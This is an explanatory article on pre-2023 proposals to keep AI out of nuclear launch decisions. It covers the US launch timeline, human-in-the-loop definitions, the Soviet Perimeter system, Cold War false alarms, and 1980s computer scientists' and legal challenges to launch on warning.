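# Proposals before 2023 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

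## What would it mean to keep AI out of a nuclear launch decision?

Every nuclear-armed state has a system of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links for detecting an attack, deciding whether to use its nuclear weapons and sending orders to its forces. The military calls this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of it since the 1960s. Before 2023, computer scientists, think tanks and a US government commission called on nuclear-armed states to promise that only humans would decide to use these weapons. In 2022, the United Kingdom, France and the United States publicly made commitments of this kind.

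A promise to keep AI out of a nuclear launch decision can rule out different things, depending on which part of the launch it covers, because the "decision" is a chain of steps that many people and machines carry out in a few minutes. The American chain is the easiest to follow from public sources.

### From detection to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power is called launch authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of Congress or the military to give the order.

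Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, gave a timetable for the hardest case, in which the United States responds to a Russian missile attack before the warheads land. Blair was a Princeton researcher and co-founder of Global Zero, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. About one minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. They send the data to warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, at Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, and at the Pentagon's war room. By minute four, the teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. If their confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring whichever advisers they can reach into an emergency conference call. At about minute nine, the head of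 Strategic Command briefs the president for about a minute on the threat and the possible responses. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. The president has until about minute 17 to decide.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that once the president wants to discuss particular strikes, the emergency conference becomes a formal "decision conference". A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of preplanned strikes. The president proves his identity with a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which does not unlock any weapons, contrary to common belief. The war room then turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that authenticate the order and the codes that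 unlock the missiles.

Launch crews receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with a sealed card from their own safe. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. A crew enters the number of the strike plan into its launch computer, unlocks the missiles and turns its keys at the set time. Each crew's key turn counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles, even if the other three crews refuse. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. By Knight-Boyle's figures, land-based missiles can be launched as little as two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall either kind after launch.

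In Blair's timetable, the first American missiles leave their silos at minute 22, and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of missiles from a submarine near the US coast at about 15 minutes, compared with 30 for a missile from Russian territory. Blair's schedule has ten minutes of work before the president starts to deliberate and five minutes after he decides, so a missile that landed in 15 minutes would leave him no time to deliberate unless the other steps went faster.

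Estimates of that time differ even for the slower attack. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes, Blair's schedule allows about seven, and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates two or three at best. The estimates differ largely because they assume different times for confirming that the attack is real.

All of these figures assume launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land. Blair (2007) called the procedure quasi-automatic and compared it to "going to war by checklist". He was describing people, who may exercise less judgement than the word "decision" suggests when they have seven minutes, a short list of options and a general waiting on the line. Others think the danger is overstated. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a president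 can always wait, since submarines would probably survive an attack and bombers can take off early, and that no president would be likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out strike. A president may also order nuclear use when nobody has attacked. There is no such deadline in that case, and General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would stop to ask the president why. The shortage of time, which is the most obvious reason for handing work to machines, therefore arises in one kind of crisis and not in nuclear decisions in general.

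### Where software already works

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists five functions for NC3 as a whole. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, gives the official definitions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Software plays a part in all five functions.

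| Function | What it covers | Examples of software at work |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Processing of satellite and radar data, warning displays, predictions of where missiles will land |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for employment | Engineering models of targets, databases of their vulnerability |
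| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about employment | Secure conference links, machine-generated identity codes |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, to stop or to disable weapons | Encryption of the order, launch computers, missile guidance |
| Force management | Assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of the forces | Logistics, such as the refuelling of bombers in flight |

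Planning shows how much calculation comes before any crisis. For each weapon and target, planners work out a "damage expectancy", the chance that the weapon arrives and does the damage they want:

damage expectancy = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences × probability of damage on arrival

With invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the result is about 0.58, and a planner might assign a second weapon to the same target. The president sees a short list of options based on this arithmetic, but not the arithmetic itself.

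The handbook describes early warning as a mixture of machine and human work. Automated displays show missile events, and staff confirm them by voice with people at the sensor sites. The system checks whether two sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar, agree. The NORAD commander then judges whether the warning is valid. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020) explains that both superpowers automated parts of early warning from the 1960s because faster radar information would leave leaders more time to decide.

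Those older systems mostly followed fixed rules. A programmer writes down what the computer must do, such as raise an alert if a reading passes a certain level, and anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. In machine learning, engineers instead give a program many examples, and the program adjusts itself until it captures statistical patterns in them. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and the designers may be unable to predict how the program will treat an input unlike the examples. SIPRI cites experiments in which image-recognition software mislabelled objects after the pictures were changed too slightly for the eye to notice, and others in which such software identified meaningless images as familiar things with over 99 per cent confidence.

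No one has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system on tests, simulations and ordinary rocket launches, and hope that a real attack looked similar. Systems with fixed rules can fail too, as the false alarms of the Cold War showed, but an engineer can usually find the faulty rule afterwards.

SIPRI observes that people tend to use "AI" for the newest computing and drop the label once a technique becomes routine. The scope of a promise to keep "AI" out of nuclear weapons would therefore shift over time. A promise about what humans must do would avoid this problem.

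### In the loop, on the loop, and out of it

The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop", while other nuclear-armed states mostly speak of "human control". A human is in the loop when a system cannot take the critical step until a person acts. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* adapts a 2012 Defense Department definition for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully automated system needs no person in either role.

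Today's missile crews are in the loop, so an officer who freezes over the key withholds a vote to launch. If the launch computers instead fired on any valid message unless an officer pressed a stop button within two minutes, the officers would be on the loop, and one who froze would let the missiles go. Because nobody can call the missiles back, this is the main difference between the two arrangements.

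Predelegation means giving launch authority in advance to someone, or something, below the national leader under stated conditions. A leader might authorize a general to fire if an attack destroys the capital, or might program the same conditions into a computer. In the computer's case, a human would still have made the decision, but perhaps years earlier and about a situation he could only imagine. Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership is destroyed, is the usual example in arguments over what counts as a human decision. Requiring that "a human decides" does not settle whether such a system is allowed unless the requirement also specifies when the human must decide.

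Another weakness of the loop vocabulary is that it describes where a person sits in the process but not what he does there. An officer who confirms whatever the screen shows is in the loop by every definition above. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Shanahan expects it to be strongest under the time pressure and ambiguity of a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), from the US defence research organisation CNA, adds that operators may lose skills they no longer practise and that AI may shorten decision time further.

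### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, which specialists call the always/never requirement. Under the Defense Department's handbook, which does not use that term, the system must ensure authorised use "under all threats and scenarios" and guard against accidental or unauthorised access. These goals conflict because each extra lock or officer makes an unordered launch less likely but gives an ordered launch one more way to fail. The voting rule for missile crews is a compromise between them, since one crew's vote is not enough to launch but three crews cannot prevent a launch by refusing.

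Automation is attractive for the "always" half because a computer does not disobey or panic, relays orders quickly, and with enough protection might keep working after an attack had killed the people in charge. But a country can prepare for such an attack without removing people from the process. The United States uses crewed aircraft. One type serves as a flying command centre, and another can launch land-based missiles if the crews on the ground are gone.

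Automation can either help or hurt "never". Coded locks are a form of automation, and they stop a rogue crew better than trust would. Knight-Boyle judges a launch without a presidential order to be extremely unlikely. But she points out that these safeguards do nothing against an order that a president gives on false information; in that case the system depends on people being willing to object. People also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A good software check might have caught that error, but a fully automated chain without such a check might have acted on the order.

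An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, concludes that "human in the loop" is too simple a test. It proposes calculating the probability of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other components, and accepting only combinations that stay below a set threshold, as regulators do for civil nuclear power. This is the right target, since the aim is to prevent accidental launches and a person's presence is only a means to it. But the probability would be hard to calculate, because an accidental launch has never happened and the conditions that would produce one, a severe crisis between nuclear powers, are the ones engineers can test least. A rule that a person must act is cruder, but an inspector with access to the system could at least check whether a launch needs a person's key.

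### Three meanings of keeping AI out

"Keeping AI out" can mean that no machine may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, that no machine may carry out the order unaided, or that no machine may shape the information the leader uses to decide. A state could follow any one of these rules while breaking the other two.

A ban on machine authorisation would require the least change from the United States, where law and procedure already reserve the launch order to the president. It would rule out delegating launch authority to a computer in advance, as well as any system that launched on its own reading of the sensors. Shanahan considers automating launch authority one of the gravest risks of AI in this field, but also well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe".

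Execution is a separate matter, because a president could give the order himself and have it travel straight to the missiles with no crew in between. Computers already encrypt the order, load the targets and guide the missile after launch, and no one proposes that officers do these things by hand. A ban on AI executing the order unaided protects the step at which someone must check the message and turn a key. Congress wrote something close to this into section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision. The protection is narrow, because crews verify that an order is authentic but have no means of judging whether the attack it answers is real.

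A literal ban on machines shaping the leader's information has been impossible since the 1960s, because a president learns of a missile launch in Siberia from satellites, computers and the people who read their displays. Any workable ban has to be weaker. It might exclude machine learning from warning systems, require a person to check each assessment against the raw data, or oblige staff to tell the leader where AI contributed. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* describes what could happen without such limits. Humans would keep the final authority to launch, while machines would assess the enemy's intentions and narrow the list of responses. Shanahan adds that the AI need not be part of NC3. A program that sorts intelligence for conventional forces may influence what reaches the president, who may not know that the program exists.

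General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would also keep a human in the loop. These two commitments are consistent if keeping AI out means that a machine may not authorise or execute a launch. If it means that a machine may not shape what the leader knows, using AI to speed up the decision could itself be a breach.

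## Has any state automated a nuclear launch?

No public evidence shows that any state has deployed a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision at the time of launch. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a retaliation system also called Dead Hand. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version but seem to have rejected it and left the final decision to officers at a protected command post. However, one well-placed official remembered the system differently.

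### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the leadership first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels that would carry the order. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, believes that this required a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. After sending the preliminary command, the leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to retaliate.

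Perimeter was for the case in which those explosions killed the leaders before they could decide. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited in 2001, describes these steps:

1. The supreme commander gives a command post permission in advance to retaliate without him, probably when he sends the preliminary command.
2. Equipment at the post confirms that it has lost contact with him.
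3. Seismic and other sensors detect nuclear explosions on national territory.
4. If all these conditions hold, the post can order a launch with its own authorisation codes.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, take off and broadcast the order and the codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* adds that the system would shut down if the post could still reach the General Staff and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack. The assumption was that someone was still alive to give the order.

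Unlike an American missile, a Soviet silo missile could launch on the rocket's signal without its regimental crew taking part. The launch itself could therefore be automatic even when a human had authorised the strike. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes an apparent test of this relay. On 13 November 1984 a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. The test suggests that the relay worked, but it doesn't show who or what would have triggered it in a war.

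### Did a human remain in the system?

The evidence is thin. The 2001 chapter draws on a few publications, mainly a book by Bruce Blair and articles by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer. Podvig's later work adds interviews and some Soviet papers.

The main testimony for an automatic system comes from Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the head of the Communist Party's department for the defence industry. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) prints notes of a June 1993 interview with him. Kataev said that the centre could fire the command rockets directly if it had no time for the normal procedure. Alternatively, he said, a leader could "unblock" a safeguard, after which sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density would fire each rocket automatically. In this second version, the leader makes the last human decision, before the attack has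 landed, and no duty officer decides anything, which makes it a clear case of predelegation to a machine.

A Soviet document from 1985 suggests that no fully automated system was in service at that time. Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, quotes Oleg Belyakov, who headed what appears to be the department Kataev advised. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Under the proposal, top commanders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. A man in his position would hardly have made that complaint if the system were already on duty. Kataev's testimony may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and Kataev's "yes" may apply to the command rockets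 and not to the automatic trigger.

The 2001 chapter describes an automatic design that planners dropped. The supreme commander could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set time, which put the human on the loop. The design was attractive because a leader with an uncertain warning could prepare retaliation and still cancel it if the alarm proved false. But according to the chapter, the decision on deployment took into account the risk that nobody would be able to stop the process once it had started.

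A human therefore probably remained in the system, and Soviet leaders probably turned down the automatic version. Podvig wrote or edited most of the work behind this conclusion, so his publications should not count as independent confirmations of each other. The 1985 document is the strongest piece of evidence because it was written at the time by someone who wanted the automatic system.

Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the officers had. An officer with strict orders to launch once the conditions were met would be in the loop but might have little to decide. Accounts also differ on how many officers there were. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article by Nicholas Thompson, describes a single man in a bunker, while Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers and says the system entered service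 in 1985.

Descriptions of Perimeter as "automated" often blur whether a person must still give the launch order. RAND describes a system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, which is true even if an officer in a bunker has to give the order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call it "semi-autonomous" because it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-level official, and that term fits the evidence better.

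### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

An officer at Perimeter's command post would have to decide whether to trust his instruments. Officers in the American and Soviet warning systems faced a milder form of this problem several times.

On 9 November 1979, American command centres received data showing a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer. The computer then sent the simulated attack to the main warning centres, a transmission that Wright (2016) calls inexplicable in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Some officers were sceptical from the start because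 relations with Moscow were fairly calm. They contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that satellites had detected none either. The Union of Concerned Scientists says six minutes had passed by then.

Sources disagree about whether this alarm or a later one prompted a famous telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant woke him to report a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at about half past two in the morning in Washington, which favours Kimball's date. The number of missiles also varies, from 2,200 in Kimball's version to about 250 in Robert Gates's memoirs, quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012). Gates was repeating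 what Brzezinski had told him.

The June 1980 alarms are much better documented. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified documents. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. A 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into this message at random. On 3 June, false numbers appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

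| Time on 3 June | What the displays showed | What officers did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | Two submarine-launched missiles at SAC, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC called NORAD, by one account, and heard that it had no sign of a launch |
| 02:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's display cleared | NORAD gave an all-clear; SAC had the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
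| 02:31 | 2,020 land-based missiles at SAC | |
| 02:37–02:39 | 200 submarine-launched missiles at the Pentagon | The Pentagon's duty officer opened a conference of the command centres |
| 02:49–02:51 | | He raised it to a "threat assessment" conference; an airborne command post took off in the Pacific |
| 02:54–02:58 | | NORAD formally ruled out an attack; the conference and SAC's alert ended |

The first conference was routine, since the centres held 1,500 to 2,000 of them a year. The second was unusual, and the only level above it was the conference that brings in the president. Yet a report to the Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that by then every command post was convinced the data were false. They said the second conference was called to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, and the timeline supports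 him, because NORAD had already said several times that it saw no attack.

NORAD then put its computers back into the faulty configuration to reproduce the error, and on 6 June the false numbers returned. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. NORAD formally ruled out an attack after three and a half minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

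Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Direct data from satellites and radars showed the officers no attack, but they had procedures to follow and gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what would happen if the screen instead showed a sophisticated AI's assessment. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its result.

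These officers did not come close to launching anything, however. Starting engines is reversible. In a memo that Time quotes, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter afterwards that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. Brown had reason to reassure the president, and no one could have been that certain. Still, the record of June 1980 shows no one who wanted to fire, though people were slow to stop a procedure.

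The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite system that had formally entered service nine months earlier. Podvig relates that a computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, could not confirm the launches on the satellite's visual picture and reported the alarm as false. He later said he had thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Because almost no Soviet documents are available, this account depends on interviews and memoirs, and its timing is less precise than that of the American alarms.

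In an Engadget *Hitting the Books* extract from their book *The New Fire*, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie write that Petrov "had made all the difference". Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov did not hold it back, and false alarms reached that level with some regularity. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act. At worst, in his view, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions that would never have come. Petrov's correct judgment helped his superiors, but Soviet procedure gave them other chances to discover that the alarm was false.

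### What the alarms can show about human judgement

A less famous incident is the best evidence for keeping people in the launch chain. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. The crew at one centre obeyed, and the crews at the others recognised the mistake. Machines built to carry out any correctly formatted order would have put every centre on alert.

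The American alarms are weaker evidence for human judgement than they appear, because officers cleared them by comparing a display with independent sensors, which software can also do. Petrov's reasoning is harder to automate. A programmer could write a rule to discount warnings of very small attacks, but only if they had thought of that case beforehand.

All of these incidents happened in peacetime, which limits what anyone can infer from them. In 1979, the calm between the superpowers was a reason to doubt the alarm. The autumn of 1983 was tense, but Petrov still found a sudden attack implausible. Podvig writes that officers were helped to dismiss false alarms partly by the expectation that nuclear war would follow a long crisis. During a war, the same reasoning would make an officer more likely to believe an alarm.

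Every alarm was also false, so the cases cannot show how well people would recognise a real attack. An officer who dismissed all warnings without looking at them would have been right every time. The cases also do not show how a president or general secretary would judge a warning, because none of these alarms is known to have reached one for a decision.

### Autonomous delivery and autonomous authorisation

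Before 2023, Russian weapons programmes revived worry about automated nuclear war. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead. Schwartz and Horowitz count Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drones among new delivery systems designed to get around missile defences, and treat automating launch decisions as a separate danger.

The distinction between autonomous delivery and an automated launch decision is sound. A drone that leaves port only after a leader has ordered a strike is autonomous in delivery, as a ballistic missile is once it has left its silo, but a human still decides to use it. That would change if a navy sent armed drones to sea during a crisis and programmed them to attack after losing contact with the capital. Such a drone would apply much the same test as Perimeter, but without a duty officer to make the final decision.

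In November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command and control systems, and The Moscow Times (2020) repeated reports that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically. Most of the evidence that Perimeter is not automatic is about the Soviet period, and Podvig allows that Russia's procedures may have changed in some respects since then.

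## Who objected to computer-controlled launch before 2015?

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 worried people who built computers for a living. In late 1981, Schaefer (1981) wrote about computer errors and nuclear attack in *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article for the magazine Science for the People. She belonged to High Technology Professionals for Peace. The same year, other computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which became the main voice of the campaign.

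Accounts differ on why CPSR was founded. The Public Sphere Project's notice of its closure, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, traces the group to opposition to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a $600 million military programme for microelectronics and artificial intelligence. But the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed that programme only in 1983. The historians Finn and DuPont say the group began out of concern about nuclear destruction, which fits the dates better. Early members read military planning documents and criticised them on technical grounds, even though their profession stood to gain from military research money.

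CPSR objected that launch on warning leaves people too little time to find out whether the computers are wrong. In a 1985 letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Weinberger and 'Star Wars'*, a member who had helped build some of the first computers wrote that members had studied whether a computer error could start a nuclear war by accident and "found it quite possible".

### Borning's argument about testing

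In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR members, opposed weapons and policies that are safe only if the computers never fail. He did not object to computers as such, and thought that warning and communications would be impossible without them. He also believed that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had come nowhere near causing a launch.

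Engineers can prevent some failures with standard error checks, but the warning messages of June 1980 had none, which Borning called a grave oversight. Spare components can keep a system running when one part breaks, but they add complexity and so new ways to fail. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software, so that the others could carry on if one failed. A software fix left a 1 in 67 chance that they would start up out of step, and this fault delayed the launch.

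Borning thought the hardest errors to remove were those in the specification, the description of what a system should do in every circumstance. On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, and nobody had accounted for the moon when specifying how the system should act.

Mathematical proof does not solve this problem. In a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) noted that researchers had proved some small operating systems and compilers correct. Borning pointed out that such a proof shows only that a program matches its written specification. Proving the 1960 system correct in this sense would not have prevented the moon alarm.

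He argued that only long use under real conditions can reveal such omissions, because designers test for circumstances they have already imagined. Routine operation soon exposes a problem like the moon. But nuclear command systems must also work when both superpowers are on high alert, and as far as the public knew, they had never operated under those conditions. Nobody could responsibly create a series of severe crises to look for faults. Programmers also keep changing the software, so a system that came through one crisis would be slightly different in the next. By one estimate that Borning quoted, 20 to 50 per cent of fixes introduce a new error.

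A crisis also makes errors more dangerous. Borning treated the American and Soviet forces as a single system, because each side watched the other's preparations and might respond to them. He described the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that these events would set off NATO's war plan, which called for one massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

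The physicist Richard Garwin thought the danger of launching on warning was manageable. He proposed a system that would launch about 50 land-based missiles on satellite warning, for use if American submarines became vulnerable. Planners would fix the response in advance, and the national leadership would judge only whether a massive attack was under way. Garwin calculated that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk of random noise imitating a launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second.

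Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading because it left out everything else that could go wrong. A code doesn't help if leaders send a genuine order in response to a false warning. Garwin's plan also made that mistake more likely because it relied on one kind of sensor, while existing procedure required two. Garwin had suggested launching the missiles unarmed and arming them in flight, so that a mistaken launch would do less harm. Borning answered that the Soviet Union might see 50 missiles approaching and retaliate.

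The argument about testing also counts against the alternative to launch on warning, which is to absorb an attack before responding. That requires command centres and communications that survive, and nobody can fully test those either. After a nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962, street lights failed in Hawaii, 800 miles away, and the electronics of the 1980s were much more sensitive. Borning acknowledged the difficulty when he discussed Bruce Blair's proposal to withhold any American retaliation for 24 hours, since it was not clear that the command system would last that long.

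The choice therefore depends on how bad each failure would be. If communications fail after an attack, the victim may be unable to retaliate, or its scattered forces may fight on without central control. If the warning system fails under a launch-on-warning policy, a country may start a nuclear war that nobody intended. The second danger seems more important in choosing a policy, because it can arise when no one has attacked. A strategist who believes that only guaranteed retaliation deters an attack would weigh the two dangers differently.

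Borning applied the same reasoning to the AI of his day. The Strategic Computing Initiative included a battle management system that would propose courses of action and send out orders, using rules that programmers had drawn from experts. He expected it to give useful answers only in situations those experts had foreseen. Machine learning has the same limit, because there is still no real nuclear attack to train or test it on.

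Borning wanted command systems that would never force leaders to launch quickly for fear of losing the ability to retaliate, rather than a promise from governments that a human would decide. His demand was stricter, since a human still decides when a president has seven minutes to judge a computer's warning. His achievement was to set out the technical case in a leading journal of his profession. The United States kept the option of launching on warning, and Blair's timetable still assumed it in 2019.

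### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger over computer-controlled launch, with CPSR's backing. He also contributed "Can a Computer Declare War?" to the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about the dangers of computers.

Johnson's complaint concerned nuclear missiles that the United States might launch in peacetime, on an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. At the Ninth Circuit's July hearing in *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), his lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that such a launch could start a war without Congress, which alone has the power to declare one. She also argued that the president would be delegating his own power to wage war to a computer. Congressional approval would resolve only the first objection, she said. Johnson asked the court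 to declare the policy unconstitutional, but not yet to order a stop to it.

One of the three judges stated the theory more clearly than Brisson had. The judge suggested that if a computer will decide whether to strike, deciding to install the system means deciding to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions, which would be predelegation to a machine.

John Penrose, who represented the government, said the issue was whether a court should consider launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's notorious 1857 ruling on slavery. He did not try to defend the policy on its merits, and relied instead on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the elected branches of government. He also argued that Congress had given its approval by paying for the research. A judge disputed this, saying that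 an appropriation does not amount to approval.

A judge then asked whether, if foreign bombers had approached American territory as at Pearl Harbor, the president would have needed to convene Congress before sending up fighters. Penrose said no. The comparison is a good answer to the claim about declaring war, because a president must be able to respond to an attack faster than Congress can meet, but not to the claim about delegation, because in the example a person looks at the evidence and gives the order.

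The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit that November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), a district judge had rejected it in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The Ninth Circuit instead cited a lack of evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy. Its ruling left open whether such a policy would be constitutional.

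A military can prepare to launch on warning without ever announcing it as policy. Borning quoted General Ellis of Strategic Air Command, who had testified that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain". Blair had gone further and testified that American forces were "operationally geared" for it.

Johnson's later challenge dealt with this problem directly. Borning described the suit, then pending, as accusing the defence secretary of already operating a launch-on-warning capability. It alleged that, because time was so short, the president's powers would pass to subordinates. This claim was closer to the facts, since officers rather than a computer assessed the warnings, but it made automation less central to the case. In a 1988 Ninth Circuit opinion, Judge Beezer wrote that the suit challenged the "implementation" of launch on warning.

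The litigation did not end the practice. Its clearest result was Penrose's concession at the 1985 hearing that a court could decide whether a president was waging war without a declaration by Congress. He maintained that Johnson's case did not raise that question.

### A human decision for missile defences

Brisson had told the judges that Johnson's case did not cover weapons meant to intercept missiles. Congress legislated on some of those weapons in 1987. President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", to build a layered defence against nuclear missiles. One layer would attack missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were still burning. Borning estimated that this layer would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, leaving a national leader almost no chance to decide.

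Borning accepted that a defence that fires by mistake is less dangerous than a missile launched by mistake. But some of the proposed defences used nuclear explosions to power X-ray lasers, and others would take off on missiles from submarines, a launch that an adversary might mistake for an attack. The programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, suggested placing important parts of the system under automatic control only during a crisis. Borning replied that this was the worst possible time for an accidental activation.

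Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) prohibits federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of command and control systems that would let a strategic defence open fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". A missile releases its warheads during the post-boost phase.

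This wording requires a human in the loop, not merely on the loop. The law still lets computers detect missiles, track them and recommend targets. It does not cover defences that attack warheads later in their flight or the launch of nuclear weapons against another country. Section 1638, the provision on carrying out a president's launch order, came nearly four decades later.

The law is also vague about who must decide and when. An "appropriate level of authority" could mean the president or a duty officer, and Congress did not specify how soon before firing the human decision must come. A commander who switched on an automatic defence at the start of a crisis, as Abrahamson had suggested, might claim to have already made the affirmative decision.

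Even so, section 224 made legally binding a requirement that CPSR and Johnson had not won for nuclear launch, and it remained law after Congress repealed a neighbouring section in 2011. It also does not depend on any definition of AI. The section includes no reasons, so its text is not evidence that the computer scientists had persuaded Congress.

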